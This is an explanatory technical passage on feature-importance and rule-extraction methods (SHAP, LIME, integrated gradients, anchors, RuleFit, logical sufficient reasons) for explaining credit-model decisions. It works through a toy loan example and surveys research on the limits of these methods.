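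Researchers have disagreed for years about which rule to use. Sarpong and Commey recount that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the marginal rule for almost every use, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional rule for risk management. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) argues for the conditional rule for finding which features carry information about the prediction. The marginal rule seems the better default for explaining a refusal, because a feature the model does not use cannot be a reason for its output. But an auditor who suspects a model uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity may learn more from the conditional rule, which would give ethnicity part of the credit.

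The conditional rule is also harder to apply. Chen and colleagues point out that very few people in a dataset will be exactly 5.879 feet tall, so there is almost nobody to average over. In the extreme case, nobody else shares any of the applicant's exact values. Each feature then identifies her on its own, and Sundararajan and Najmi show that all features get equal credit whatever the model does. Analysts therefore have to estimate the conditional distribution, for instance by assuming it is Gaussian or by training another model, and the estimate is difficult to check.

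A variant of the marginal rule draws each absent feature separately, so it also ignores the correlations among the absent features. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated this variant the clearest, but clarity counts towards plausibility, and the variant produces even more impossible people than the marginal rule. *RelShap* (2026) also describes a causal rule, which changes the absent features according to a diagram of what causes what. This rule would be attractive, but lenders rarely have such a diagram.

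### Exact and sampled values

To compute exact Shapley values directly, the analyst needs the model's output for every combination of present and absent features. The loan model has 16 combinations, and each additional feature doubles the number. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so a fast exact method for every kind of model is unlikely to exist.

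The simplest way around this is to try a random sample of orders. The estimate is right on average, but halving its typical error takes four times as many orders. Pairing each sampled combination with its opposite, in which the present features are absent and the absent ones present, improves the estimate with little extra computation.

Chen and colleagues compared sampling methods on three datasets, using tree models for which they could compute the exact answer. A paired version of KernelSHAP, a method based on regression, approached the exact answer fastest with 10 and with 79 features. With 280 features, adaptive methods, which took more samples for the features whose effects varied most, did better. The researchers suspected this was because many features hardly mattered, so they added 100 useless features to the smallest dataset. All the methods slowed down, but the adaptive ones slowed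 down least.

Newer methods also choose their samples adaptively. *ShapleyOG* (2026) picks each new combination based on earlier results, and cuts the overhead of a previous adaptive method by a factor of up to 1,634. At equal total computing time, it had a lower average error than the best non-adaptive methods once a single model evaluation took a tenth of a second and the budget was several thousand evaluations. This helps with slow models, but the benefit is less clear for a typical credit model, which runs much faster.

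### LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, approximates a black box near one case with a simple model, usually a linear one. It works as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the case by switching off some of its features.
2. Run the black box on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
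4. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using the weights and a limited number of features.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. A user needs no access to the inside of the black box.

The coefficients depend heavily on the weights. Suppose the analyst uses all 16 versions of the loan applicant, keeps all four features, and multiplies a copy's weight by w for every feature that differs from the applicant's. The coefficients of H and U are then 4/(1 + w), while D keeps 3 and Q keeps 2.5. If all copies count equally (w = 1), H and U get 2 each, as with Shapley values. If w is 1/3, they get 3 each and tie with D. As w approaches 0, they approach 4, the effect of removing either problem from this applicant. Each set of coefficients correctly describes the model over a neighbourhood of a different size. But at w = 1/3 the coefficients add up to 11.5, more than the gap of 9.5.

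Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, worked out which weights make the same kind of regression produce Shapley values. Their method is KernelSHAP. A copy with k of the n features present gets the weight:

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. With four features, copies with one or three features present get a weight of 1/4, and copies with two get 1/8. For k = 0 and k = 4 the weight is infinite, so the linear model must match the loan model's output exactly for the reference and the applicant. On the loan model, this again gives 2, 2, 3 and 2.5. With many features, KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the copies.

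KernelSHAP works for any model and is the better choice if the contributions have to add up. LIME is better for exploring how a model behaves near one case. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a text classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion.

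### TreeSHAP

Sampling is unnecessary for models made of decision trees, including the gradient boosting models common in finance. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes TreeSHAP, which quickly computes exact Shapley values for these models.

The loan model, for example, is equivalent to three small trees. The first tree checks H and then U, and adds 4 only at the end point, or leaf, where both are present. Only H and U determine whether a person reaches that leaf, so the 4 has to be split only between them, even if the model has hundreds of features. TreeSHAP calculates the split for every leaf and adds up the results, which linearity allows. The work is roughly proportional to the number of trees, times the number of leaves per tree, times the square of the depth. For 500 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of 5, this is about 400,000 steps. Later algorithms such as *Linear TreeShap*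 (2022) are faster.

TreeSHAP has two versions, which can give different numbers. The interventional version applies the marginal rule exactly to a set of reference cases the user supplies. The path-dependent version needs no reference cases. When it reaches a check on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the number of training cases that took it.

*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) explains the problem with this shortcut. Suppose a tree checks income before age, and age is absent. The training cases that reached the age check all fell on one side of the income check, so their ages are not typical of the population if age and income are correlated. The result is therefore a biased estimate of the marginal value, and Chen and colleagues classify it as a biased estimate of the conditional value too. The interventional version is preferable whenever suitable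 reference cases are available.

### Integrated gradients

Neural networks allow a different shortcut, because software can quickly compute their gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each input changes. But the gradient at the applicant's own values can be misleading. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1. Its slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so the gradient there makes x look irrelevant.

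Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a reference x′ (which they call the baseline) to the actual input x. For input i, the integrated gradient is:

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂F/∂x(i), evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′), dα

F is the network's output and α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the input. If the analyst treats the loan features as numbers between 0 and 1, the slope of the log-odds with respect to H at fraction α is 4α. The slope averages 2 between the baseline and the input, so H gets 2, the same as its Shapley value.

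Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. The first input is always the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. Shapley values give each input half. The researchers call preferring either result somewhat subjective. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that the contributions still add up along any other path from the baseline to the input, but that symmetric inputs may no longer get equal credit.

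Software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check that the contributions add up to the difference between the two outputs, and to use more steps if they don't. Choosing the baseline is harder. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an input that contains no signal and has an output near zero, such as a black image. Sarpong and Commey consider black almost always wrong for images, because dark pixels can be meaningful, and they prefer a blurred or average image. But any single baseline, including an average image, gives little or no credit to pixels that resemble it.

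### Permutation importance

The methods above each explain a single case. Permutation importance is a global measure of how much a model's performance depends on a feature. The analyst measures the model's error on data with known outcomes, then shuffles one feature's values among the people in the data and measures the error again. The increase in error is that feature's importance.

Suppose that, in the invented population of past applicants, the model would refuse exactly the people who would have defaulted. Its error rate is then 0. Shuffling H alone or U alone makes 12.5% of the decisions wrong, while shuffling D alone or Q alone makes only 6.25% wrong. The errors for D all come from people who have H and U but neither D nor Q, and who receive someone else's missed payments (D) in the shuffle. Nobody in the original population has missed payments without inquiries (Q), so D's importance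 comes entirely from impossible applicants, as can also happen with the marginal rule.

Another method computes Shapley values for many people and averages their absolute sizes. *Explainable AI for Trees* reports that this method, unlike permutation, does not miss complex interactions between features. However, it measures a feature's influence on the output, while permutation measures its influence on accuracy. A feature that pushes scores up and down without improving predictions could therefore look important by Shapley values and useless by permutation. Neither number should be given as a reason in a refusal letter, because both describe the average customer.

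### Choosing a method

| Method | Model | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | Decision trees, alone or combined | How does this score differ from the reference, feature by feature? |
| KernelSHAP | Any model, if sampling is affordable | The same |
| LIME | Any model | How does the output change near this case? |
| Integrated gradients | Neural networks | Which pixels, words or other inputs raised this output above the baseline? |
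| Permutation importance | Any model, with known outcomes | Which features does the model's accuracy depend on? |

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) calls Shapley values the de facto standard in current practice, and *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the most common packages use the marginal rule. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend interventional TreeSHAP as the default, with LIME and KernelSHAP as reasonable options for models without trees. A lender explaining individual decisions from a gradient boosting model would need a good reason to choose any other method in the table. Integrated gradients don't work on such a model, because a tree's output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

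### Reporting a contribution

The loan example has produced values of 2, 4, 1.5 and 5/12 for H, so the number alone tells a reader very little. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. Some of its items concern tests of the explanation, but these are the ones that another analyst needs to reproduce a number:

- the model and its version, the case, and the output explained
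- what counts as a feature, and whether the analyst grouped or rescaled any
- the reference profile, or the reference data and how many cases they contain
- the rule for filling in absent features, or LIME's way of making and weighting copies
- the method, including the number of samples or steps and the random seed

The software version belongs on the list too. SHAP changed its default for absent features from "interventional" to "auto" in version 0.47, so "default settings" does not identify a method unless the version is also given. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, added a message that appears when the package uses only a sample of the user's reference data. Anyone with an earlier version should check how many cases it used.

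Sampled values also need an estimate of their uncertainty. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies LIME's random copies as one source of uncertainty, which an analyst can measure by repeating the calculation with different seeds. Uncertainty about the reference population is harder to measure. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* found that shapr and xplainfi, two packages for the conditional rule, still offered no confidence intervals with established guarantees.

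The report can be short for a small model. For the loan applicant's first set of numbers, it only needs to say that they are exact Shapley values of the log-odds for four yes/no features, compared with one applicant who has none of the four problems. It doesn't need to describe a population, because there is only one reference applicant, or record a random seed, because all 16 combinations were computed.

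## What feature importance does not show

Missed payments (D) contributed most to the refused applicant's log-odds, but removing them would not have got her the loan, while removing her short history (H) or her high use of her limit (U) would have. Researchers have proved several general results about what contributions do not show. They disagree mostly about whether the proofs' assumptions fit real models and what "important" means.

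### Features that only cancel noise

Suppose a lender wants to predict z, which is 1 for people who will default and −1 for people who will repay. It has two measurements of each person. The first is z plus some noise η, and the second is the same noise:

x1 = z + η

x2 = η

On its own, x2 is useless for prediction because it is independent of z. But x1 − x2 = z, so the best model subtracts x2 from x1 and makes no errors. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable, meaning a feature that is unrelated to the outcome but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

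If someone has z = 1 and η = 3, then x1 is 4 and x2 is 3. With a reference of zero for both features, the Shapley values are 4 for x1 and −3 for x2. From these values, this person would probably conclude, wrongly, that people with a high x2 are more likely to repay.

A feature's high importance does not show that the feature itself is related to the outcome. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from lending. A model might use age only to remove age-related differences from other features that do predict default. Age would then look important even if it had no relationship with default.

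Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated what popular methods do in a more general version, where the noise in the two features is correlated but not identical. These methods all gave x2 some importance:

- gradients, integrated gradients and LIME
- SHAP, under both the marginal and the conditional rule
- permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one feature varies
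- counterfactual explanations

Keeping only the top-ranked features does not solve the problem, because the weight of x2 can be more than twice that of x1.

A few methods correctly gave x2 zero. The simplest, called Pattern, uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the noise-free calculation above, the output is z, so x1 gets Cov(z + η, z) = 1 and x2 gets Cov(η, z) = 0. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended the idea to single decisions of non-linear models. Their method, PatternLocal, converts the weights of a local linear model such as LIME's. It gave fewer false attributions than other methods on a benchmark of non-linear tasks.

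In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (npj Artificial Intelligence, 2026), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues propose that a method should give importance only to features that are statistically associated with the outcome. They call this the "statistical association property" and argue that people rely on it whenever they use importance scores to check a model, make a scientific discovery or decide what to change. Readable models have the same problem, because someone can read x1 − x2 and still misunderstand why x2 is there.

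### Explaining the model or the world

One reply is that −3 is correct, because the model does subtract x2 and an explanation of the model should include that. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), from Haufe's own group, had already distinguished a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the target. Afroogh and colleagues, who include Haufe, likewise write that such methods by default explain "the model, not the world".

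This reply seems right for a refusal letter, at least in the US, where the letter must describe the factors the lender actually scored. Pattern would be the wrong tool because it can give zero to a feature the model uses, and a high score to a feature the model ignores if that feature is correlated with the output.

A large contribution does not show an auditor how the model uses a feature. Suppose an auditor finds that gender has a large contribution. The model may be treating gender as a sign of default, or it may be removing an irrelevant effect of gender from another feature, which would make the output depend less on gender. The contribution alone cannot distinguish the two. *Feature salience* (2026) makes the same point about a watermark in an image, which could be a shortcut to the answer or a nuisance that the model has learned to cancel.

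Suppressors also make contributions a poor guide to what to change. Changing the noise η would move x1 and x2 together and leave the model's output the same, even though both features had large contributions. Haufe and colleagues add that changing the output need not change the real outcome. For example, a loan applicant who followed a lender's advice to change x2 alone could raise her score, but she would be no more likely to repay.

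### Different models with the same contributions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study only the model's behavior, not the real world. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, published in PNAS in 2024, they show that feature contributions can fail to reveal even how the model behaves on inputs close to the applicant's.

A feature's contribution to a prediction does not show how changing that feature would change the prediction. For example, two models predict default from income alone. An applicant earns £30,000 and the reference applicant earns £50,000. Both models give log-odds of default of 1 at £30,000 and 0 at £50,000. In the first model, the log-odds fall steadily as income rises. In the second, they rise to 1.5 at £32,000 before they fall. Because income is the only feature, its contribution is the whole difference of 1 in both models. But a £2,000 raise would help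 the applicant under the first model and hurt her under the second.

The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is another name for the efficiency property of Shapley values. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the contribution it would get from its own function alone.

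The theorem also needs two assumptions about the setting:

- The feature can take many values, and some of the reference cases lie outside the neighbourhood of interest.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks can be.

No test that uses only the contributions can reliably distinguish between any two ways the model might behave near the applicant, such as rising or falling with income. The rates at which a test correctly recognises each behaviour, each measured on the model where it does worst, add up to at most 100%, which is no better than tossing a coin. The proof generalises the income example by showing that, for any local behaviour and any contribution, there is a model that has both, because it can take whatever values are needed far from the applicant.

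Someone who has only the feature contributions cannot infer whether to raise or lower a feature, or whether the output responds to it at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. But a Shapley value near zero does not always mean that the criterion has no effect.

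The theorem is about the worst case, so the researchers tested whether the problem also occurs in models produced by ordinary training. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They then used the contributions to guess which direction of change would raise the output, and which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but not on the images. This is good evidence that the problem occurs in ordinary neural networks, but weaker evidence about the gradient boosting models common in finance, which the experiments did not include. The outputs of those models change in steps, so the theorem does not strictly cover them, although the income example works just as well with steps.

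The theorem does not cover the loan model either, because that model's features are all yes or no. If a model is a weighted sum of its features, the contributions do show the right direction.

The limit also applies only to someone who has just the contributions to go on. A lender can enter a higher income and run the model again, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test. In one of their examples, an analyst wants to know whether a 5% change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs detect over 90% of such cases without false alarms. That many runs is practical for a typical credit model. The applicant can't run the model, so the lender should run the test and report the result.

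### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues ask whether an explanation excludes anything at all in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026). They start with every model that the applicant considers possible and keep those that would give her the same output. From this first group, they form a second group of models that would also give her the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the second group can produce fewer patterns of outputs than the first for some random sample of other people. An explanation can meet this standard while excluding very little.

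Many explanations fail even so:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions whose gradient is limited and changes slowly |
| SHAP, marginal rule | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Rule that holds for most cases it covers | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Rule that holds for every case it covers | | Trees of any depth |
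| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Trees of any depth, continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth, continuous functions |

The SHAP result holds because an applicant's Shapley values depend only on the average output and the outputs for profiles that share at least one exact feature value with hers. A tree of unlimited depth can put any finite number of other people into their own tiny leaves and give them any outputs without changing her Shapley values. Explaining more decisions does not help, for the same reason.

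Theorems by Günther and colleagues show that a rule without exceptions and a nearest counterfactual are informative even for very complex models, because each guarantees the decision for a whole region around the applicant. This limits how broadly one can read their conjecture that useful explanations are available for every case only if the model is already simple. The guarantee is hard to get in practice, though, since search methods usually find a close counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest.

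Real lenders limit the depth of their trees. SHAP is informative for a single tree of depth 5, because such a tree has at most 32 leaves. But adding up 500 of these trees can produce the equivalent of one tree 2,500 levels deep, and knowing that limit rules out very little. The applicant also has to know the limit for it to help, so Günther and colleagues suggest supplementing explanations with information about the model's complexity or stability.

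The more serious objection is that the definition requires certainty. An applicant may reasonably think that a very irregular credit model is unlikely, even if she cannot rule it out. The researchers leave such probabilistic arguments to future work. They also accept that uninformative explanations can help people explore data and find bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does less harm.

### Irrelevant features with high scores

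Since 2023, Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues have argued that even exact Shapley values can rank features wrongly. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with a model that has two yes/no features, here called a and b:

| a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

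The case to explain is the first row, where a is 1, so the output is 1 whatever b is. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of feature values that fixes the output whatever the other features are. The researchers call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason. Here the only sufficient reason is a = 1, so b is irrelevant.

The Shapley values suggest the opposite. If all four rows are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Fixing a first raises the average by 0.25, to 1. Fixing b first raises it to 1.25, and then fixing a lowers it by 0.25, to 1. The two effects of a cancel, so its Shapley value is 0. The effects of b are +0.5 and 0, so its Shapley value is their average, 0.25.

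*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such reversals exist for yes/no functions with any number of features. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the result to models whose output changes gradually. Neither proof shows how common these reversals are in trained models.

A defender of Shapley values can answer that 0.25 is right because it describes how feature b moved the expected output, averaged over whether one already knows feature a. Létoffé and colleagues call a score misleading when it disagrees with relevance, so their proof depends on accepting relevance as the meaning of importance. But an applicant who saw a score of zero for feature a would surely think it made no difference, even though changing it is the only way to get a different output. The criticism therefore seems fair for explanations given to the public,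 and less fair for those given to a developer who knows what the average means.

The researchers' corrected scores keep Shapley's formula but change v(S), which is now 1 if the feature values in S guarantee the decision and 0 otherwise. In the example, feature a gets a score of 1 and feature b gets 0.

The refused loan applicant has two sufficient reasons: {H, U, D} and {H, U, Q}, where Q is her recent inquiries. Her corrected scores are 5/12 each for H and U, and 1/12 each for D and Q. These equal the Shapley values of the decision when the reference is an applicant with no problems, because the lender has the least reason to refuse that applicant. If some of her feature values lead to a refusal when the rest are taken from the reference applicant, they lead to a refusal whatever the rest are.

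For larger models, the tool nuSHAP estimates the corrected scores. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top features. The average was 0.84 on a small iris dataset, but at most 0.43 on the three datasets with boosted trees, and about 0 on handwritten digits. The choice of scores can therefore change the ranking substantially, although the comparison can't show which ranking is better.

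The corrected scores also have a practical weakness. Checking whether a set of values guarantees a decision is hard for complex models, so nuSHAP may check only a sample of cases. If the sample is the training data and nobody else in it has the applicant's exact income, her income alone counts as guaranteeing the decision.

### Questions an importance score can answer

Because of these and other problems, Afroogh and colleagues want experts to verify what black-box models produce, instead of having researchers try to explain the models to users. They compare this to paracetamol, which doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. They still consider the existing explanation methods useful for debugging. Verification could well be the better way to decide whether a credit model is fit for use, but it would not give a refused applicant the reasons the law entitles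 her to.

Lenders will therefore go on using importance scores, and they need to know which questions the scores can answer.

| Question | Does the score answer it? |
|---|---|
| How much did each feature move this output away from the reference? | Yes, given the output, the reference and the rule for absent features |
| Which features should a developer investigate first? | Yes, as a rough guide |
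| Does a score of zero mean that the model ignores the feature? | Only if the model is a weighted sum and the applicant differs from the reference on that feature |
| Would changing this feature alone have got her the loan? | Only if the model is a weighted sum; otherwise the lender has to run it again |
| Would the model treat similar applicants in the same way? | Only with a known and fairly strict limit on its complexity |
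| Do people with this feature default more often? | Only with data on how the features and the outcome are related |
| Was the decision wrong? | No |
| Would changing this feature make her more likely to repay? | No |
| Does this feature cause default? | No, this takes an experiment or well-supported causal assumptions |

Feature importance does not show whether the input data is correct. D contributes 3 whether the applicant missed payments or the credit agency confused her with someone else. Seeing missed payments in the letter may help her discover such a mistake, but only because she knows whether she paid.

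## Getting rules that people can read

The loan model's exact rule for refusals is short. The lender refuses anyone who has a short credit history (H), high use of the limit (U), and either missed payments (D) or many recent inquiries (Q). The applicant can work out from this rule, but not from a list of contributions, that dealing with her missed payments alone will not get her the loan.

A lender that uses a black-box model has no such rule. It can extract one by growing or searching for rules that imitate the model, or it can replace the model with one that people can read. Extraction leaves the decisions as accurate as before, but the rules may describe them wrongly. A readable model needs no separate description, but its decisions may be less accurate.

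### Growing a tree from the model's outputs

A surrogate is a simple model trained to imitate a black box. As *Concept Tree* (2019) describes it, the black box still makes the decisions and the surrogate explains them. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the two agree.

The best-known method for growing a surrogate tree is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, published in 1996. An ordinary tree algorithm learns from a fixed set of past cases, so it has fewer cases to learn from at each step down the tree. TREPAN avoids this by making up new cases and running the black box on them:

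1. Run the black box on the training cases, and use its decisions in place of the real outcomes.
2. Pick the leaf to split next. Its priority is the share of cases that reach it, times the share of those on which the tree and the black box disagree.
3. Make up further cases that would reach this leaf, until there are at least 1,000, and run the black box on them.
4. Choose the condition that best separates the decisions. It can be a single condition or of the form "at least m of these n".
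5. Stop splitting a leaf when almost all its cases get the same decision, and stop the whole tree at a size limit (15 splits in the experiments).

For the loan model, a tree with three splits is enough: H, then U, then "at least one of D and Q".

The priorities in step 2 favour large groups. A leaf that half of all applicants reach, with 20% disagreement, has priority 0.1, so it goes ahead of a leaf that 10% reach with 50% disagreement, which has priority 0.05. This is a sensible way to raise overall fidelity quickly, but refused applicants are often a small group.

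Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on neural networks for four tasks, including diagnosing heart disease and finding genes in DNA. The trees agreed with the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of unseen cases and averaged only 9 to 12 splits. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) later chose its made-up cases by active sampling and reached higher fidelity than the standard tree algorithm CART on every problem tested.

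The made-up cases matter most when features occur together in the data. Suppose everyone in the lender's records has either both D and Q or neither. A tree grown only from these records cannot separate the effects of D and Q, so it might produce the rule "refuse if H, U and D". That rule would have perfect fidelity on the records but would be wrong about an applicant with H, U and Q but not D. TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it would make up such an applicant and find that Q counts too. But the made-up applicants can be as unrealistic as those of the marginal rule for Shapley values.

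### Fidelity for the people who were refused

A rule can score well on a single measure of fidelity and still be useless. The table compares three rules with the loan model, first over all sixteen combinations of features and then over the invented past applicants from the permutation example. Among those applicants, H, U and the pair of D and Q each occur half the time, independently of one another.

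| Rule | Agreement over 16 combinations | Refused combinations it identifies | Agreement over past applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if H and U and (D or Q) | 16 of 16 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Refuse if H and U | 15 of 16 | 3 of 3 | 87.5% |
| Never refuse | 13 of 16 | 0 of 3 | 87.5% |

The rule "never refuse" misses every refusal, yet it matches the model on 13 of 16 combinations and, among past applicants, ties with a rule that identifies every refusal. The lender should therefore report fidelity separately for the people the model refused and the people it accepted. It should also report how often the model refuses when the rule does, which for "refuse if H and U" is three combinations in four.

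Other groups of cases can also need their own fidelity figure. *NN2Rules* (2022) measures fidelity on the cases that a neural network gets wrong, because developers often use explanations to find out why a model fails. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) trained deep networks so that small trees could imitate them. The trees agreed with the networks in 89% of cases on average, but a network could still disagree with its tree on difficult examples. In lending, the difficult examples are probably the applicants near the approval threshold, who also have the best grounds for contesting a refusal.

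### Searching for a rule around one decision

An applicant doesn't need a tree for everybody. Anchors, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, searches for one rule that covers her case and almost always leads to the same decision. It uses two measures:

precision(A) = the probability that a random case gets her decision, given that it meets rule A

coverage(A) = the probability that a random case meets rule A

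An anchor is a rule that applies to the person whose decision is being explained and has at least a chosen level of precision, usually 95%. If several rules qualify, the algorithm picks the one with the largest coverage.

Suppose each of the four loan features is present half the time, independently. The search starts with an empty rule, which has a precision of 3/16, or 19%, because the model refuses three of the sixteen combinations. Adding H raises the precision to 37.5%, and adding U raises it to 75%. Adding either D or Q raises it to 100%, so the search returns {H, U, D} or {H, U, Q}, each with a coverage of 12.5%.

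With a real model, the algorithm must estimate each rule's precision from samples. It keeps sampling the rule that looks best and its closest competitor until it can tell with enough confidence which is more precise. Sampling every candidate equally would waste most of the samples on poor rules. The algorithm also keeps the ten best candidates at each length, so one bad early choice cannot spoil the search.

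Whether a set of conditions counts as an anchor depends on where the random cases come from. If 80% of applicants had missed payments and, independently, 80% had many inquiries, then 96% of those with H and U would have at least one of the two. {H, U} would then count as an anchor, even though the lender gives a loan to anyone who has only those two problems.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on income, reoffending and loan data with three kinds of model. On unseen cases that met their conditions, the anchors gave the right prediction 93% to 99.7% of the time on average. LIME's explanations, applied to every unseen case, gave the right prediction 66% to 81% of the time. The anchors' weakness was coverage, which ranged from 1% to 29%. Some anchors were short. For one model of loans from the website Lending Club, a FICO credit score of 649 or less was enough for the prediction "bad loan".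 But for a person whose predicted chance of a high income was 57%, close to the threshold, the anchor needed nine conditions, including race, sex, country and occupation. Such a rule describes hardly anyone else, though it shows that almost any change would alter the prediction.

A rule can have high precision on samples without guaranteeing the decision. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) checked explanations of neural networks with verification tools and found that at most 25% of those from Anchors and a similar method guaranteed the decision.

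### Building a set of weighted rules

RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, introduced, describes a whole model with many small rules that each add something to the score. It first grows several hundred small trees and turns every branch into a rule. A tree with t leaves yields 2(t − 1) rules, so 500 trees with four leaves each yield 3,000. A regression then gives each rule a weight:

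F(x) = a(0) + sum over k of a(k) × r(k)

Here r(k) is 1 if the case meets rule k and 0 otherwise. The regression weights a(k) minimise the prediction error plus a penalty, λ × sum of |a(k)|. This penalty, known as the lasso, sets many weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer rules.

The loan model already has this form, with one rule for each of its three terms. Friedman and Popescu fitted their rules to real outcomes, but an analyst explaining a black box fits the rules to its outputs instead.

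*Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (Sovrano, 2025) proposes RuleSHAP, an improvement that uses Shapley values to guide the process. RuleSHAP computes each feature's typical Shapley value over all cases, gives important features a better chance of appearing in the trees, and divides each rule's penalty by the average importance of its features. Rules about important features are therefore more likely to be kept, but a feature with a misleadingly high Shapley value also gets an undeserved advantage.

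Sovrano tested RuleSHAP by instructing five language models to write differently about topics that met certain conditions, such as being uncommon but positive. RuleSHAP's top-ranked rule exactly matched the condition in the instructions in 57% of cases on average, against 31% for RuleFit and none for surrogate trees. But RuleSHAP and RuleFit were almost equal in how well their top rules identified the right topics, with median correlations of 0.76 and 0.75. RuleSHAP's advantage is therefore mostly in stating the condition correctly. This matters in an explanation because a rule that identifies the right people by the wrong feature gives them a false reason.

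### Proving that some features were enough

Logical solvers can find rules that always hold, rather than 95% of the time as with an anchor. Such a rule is called a sufficient reason, and it is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are.

To find one, a solver can start with all the loan applicant's features and try to release them one at a time. Releasing H fails because she would have got the loan without a short history. Releasing U fails for the same reason. Releasing D works because H, U and Q still lead to a refusal. Once D is released, Q has to stay, so the result is {H, U, Q}. If the solver had tried Q before D, it would have found {H, U, D}.

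With four features, the solver can try every combination. For larger models, it translates the model into logical formulas and searches for a counterexample, a case that keeps the fixed values but gets the other decision. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* explains that the number of searches grows only in proportion to the number of features. However, a single search can be very slow.

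The time this takes depends on the model and on whether the lender wants any sufficient reason or the smallest one. The table combines results from *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) and *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022). "Fast" means the time grows at most as a fixed power of the model's size.

| Model | Checking one candidate set | Finding a sufficient reason | Finding the smallest |
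|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with a threshold | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Single decision tree | Fast | Fast | NP-hard |
| Neural network | coNP-complete | Needs many hard checks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, probably harder still |

These are worst cases, and solvers often do better in practice. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) reports that the methods that handle the most trees in random forests use solvers for logical satisfiability and normally look for one explanation at a time. Similar solvers work for boosted trees. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (Takemura, Otani and Inoue, 2026) uses a more flexible kind of solver that can list every explanation but does poorly on large forests.

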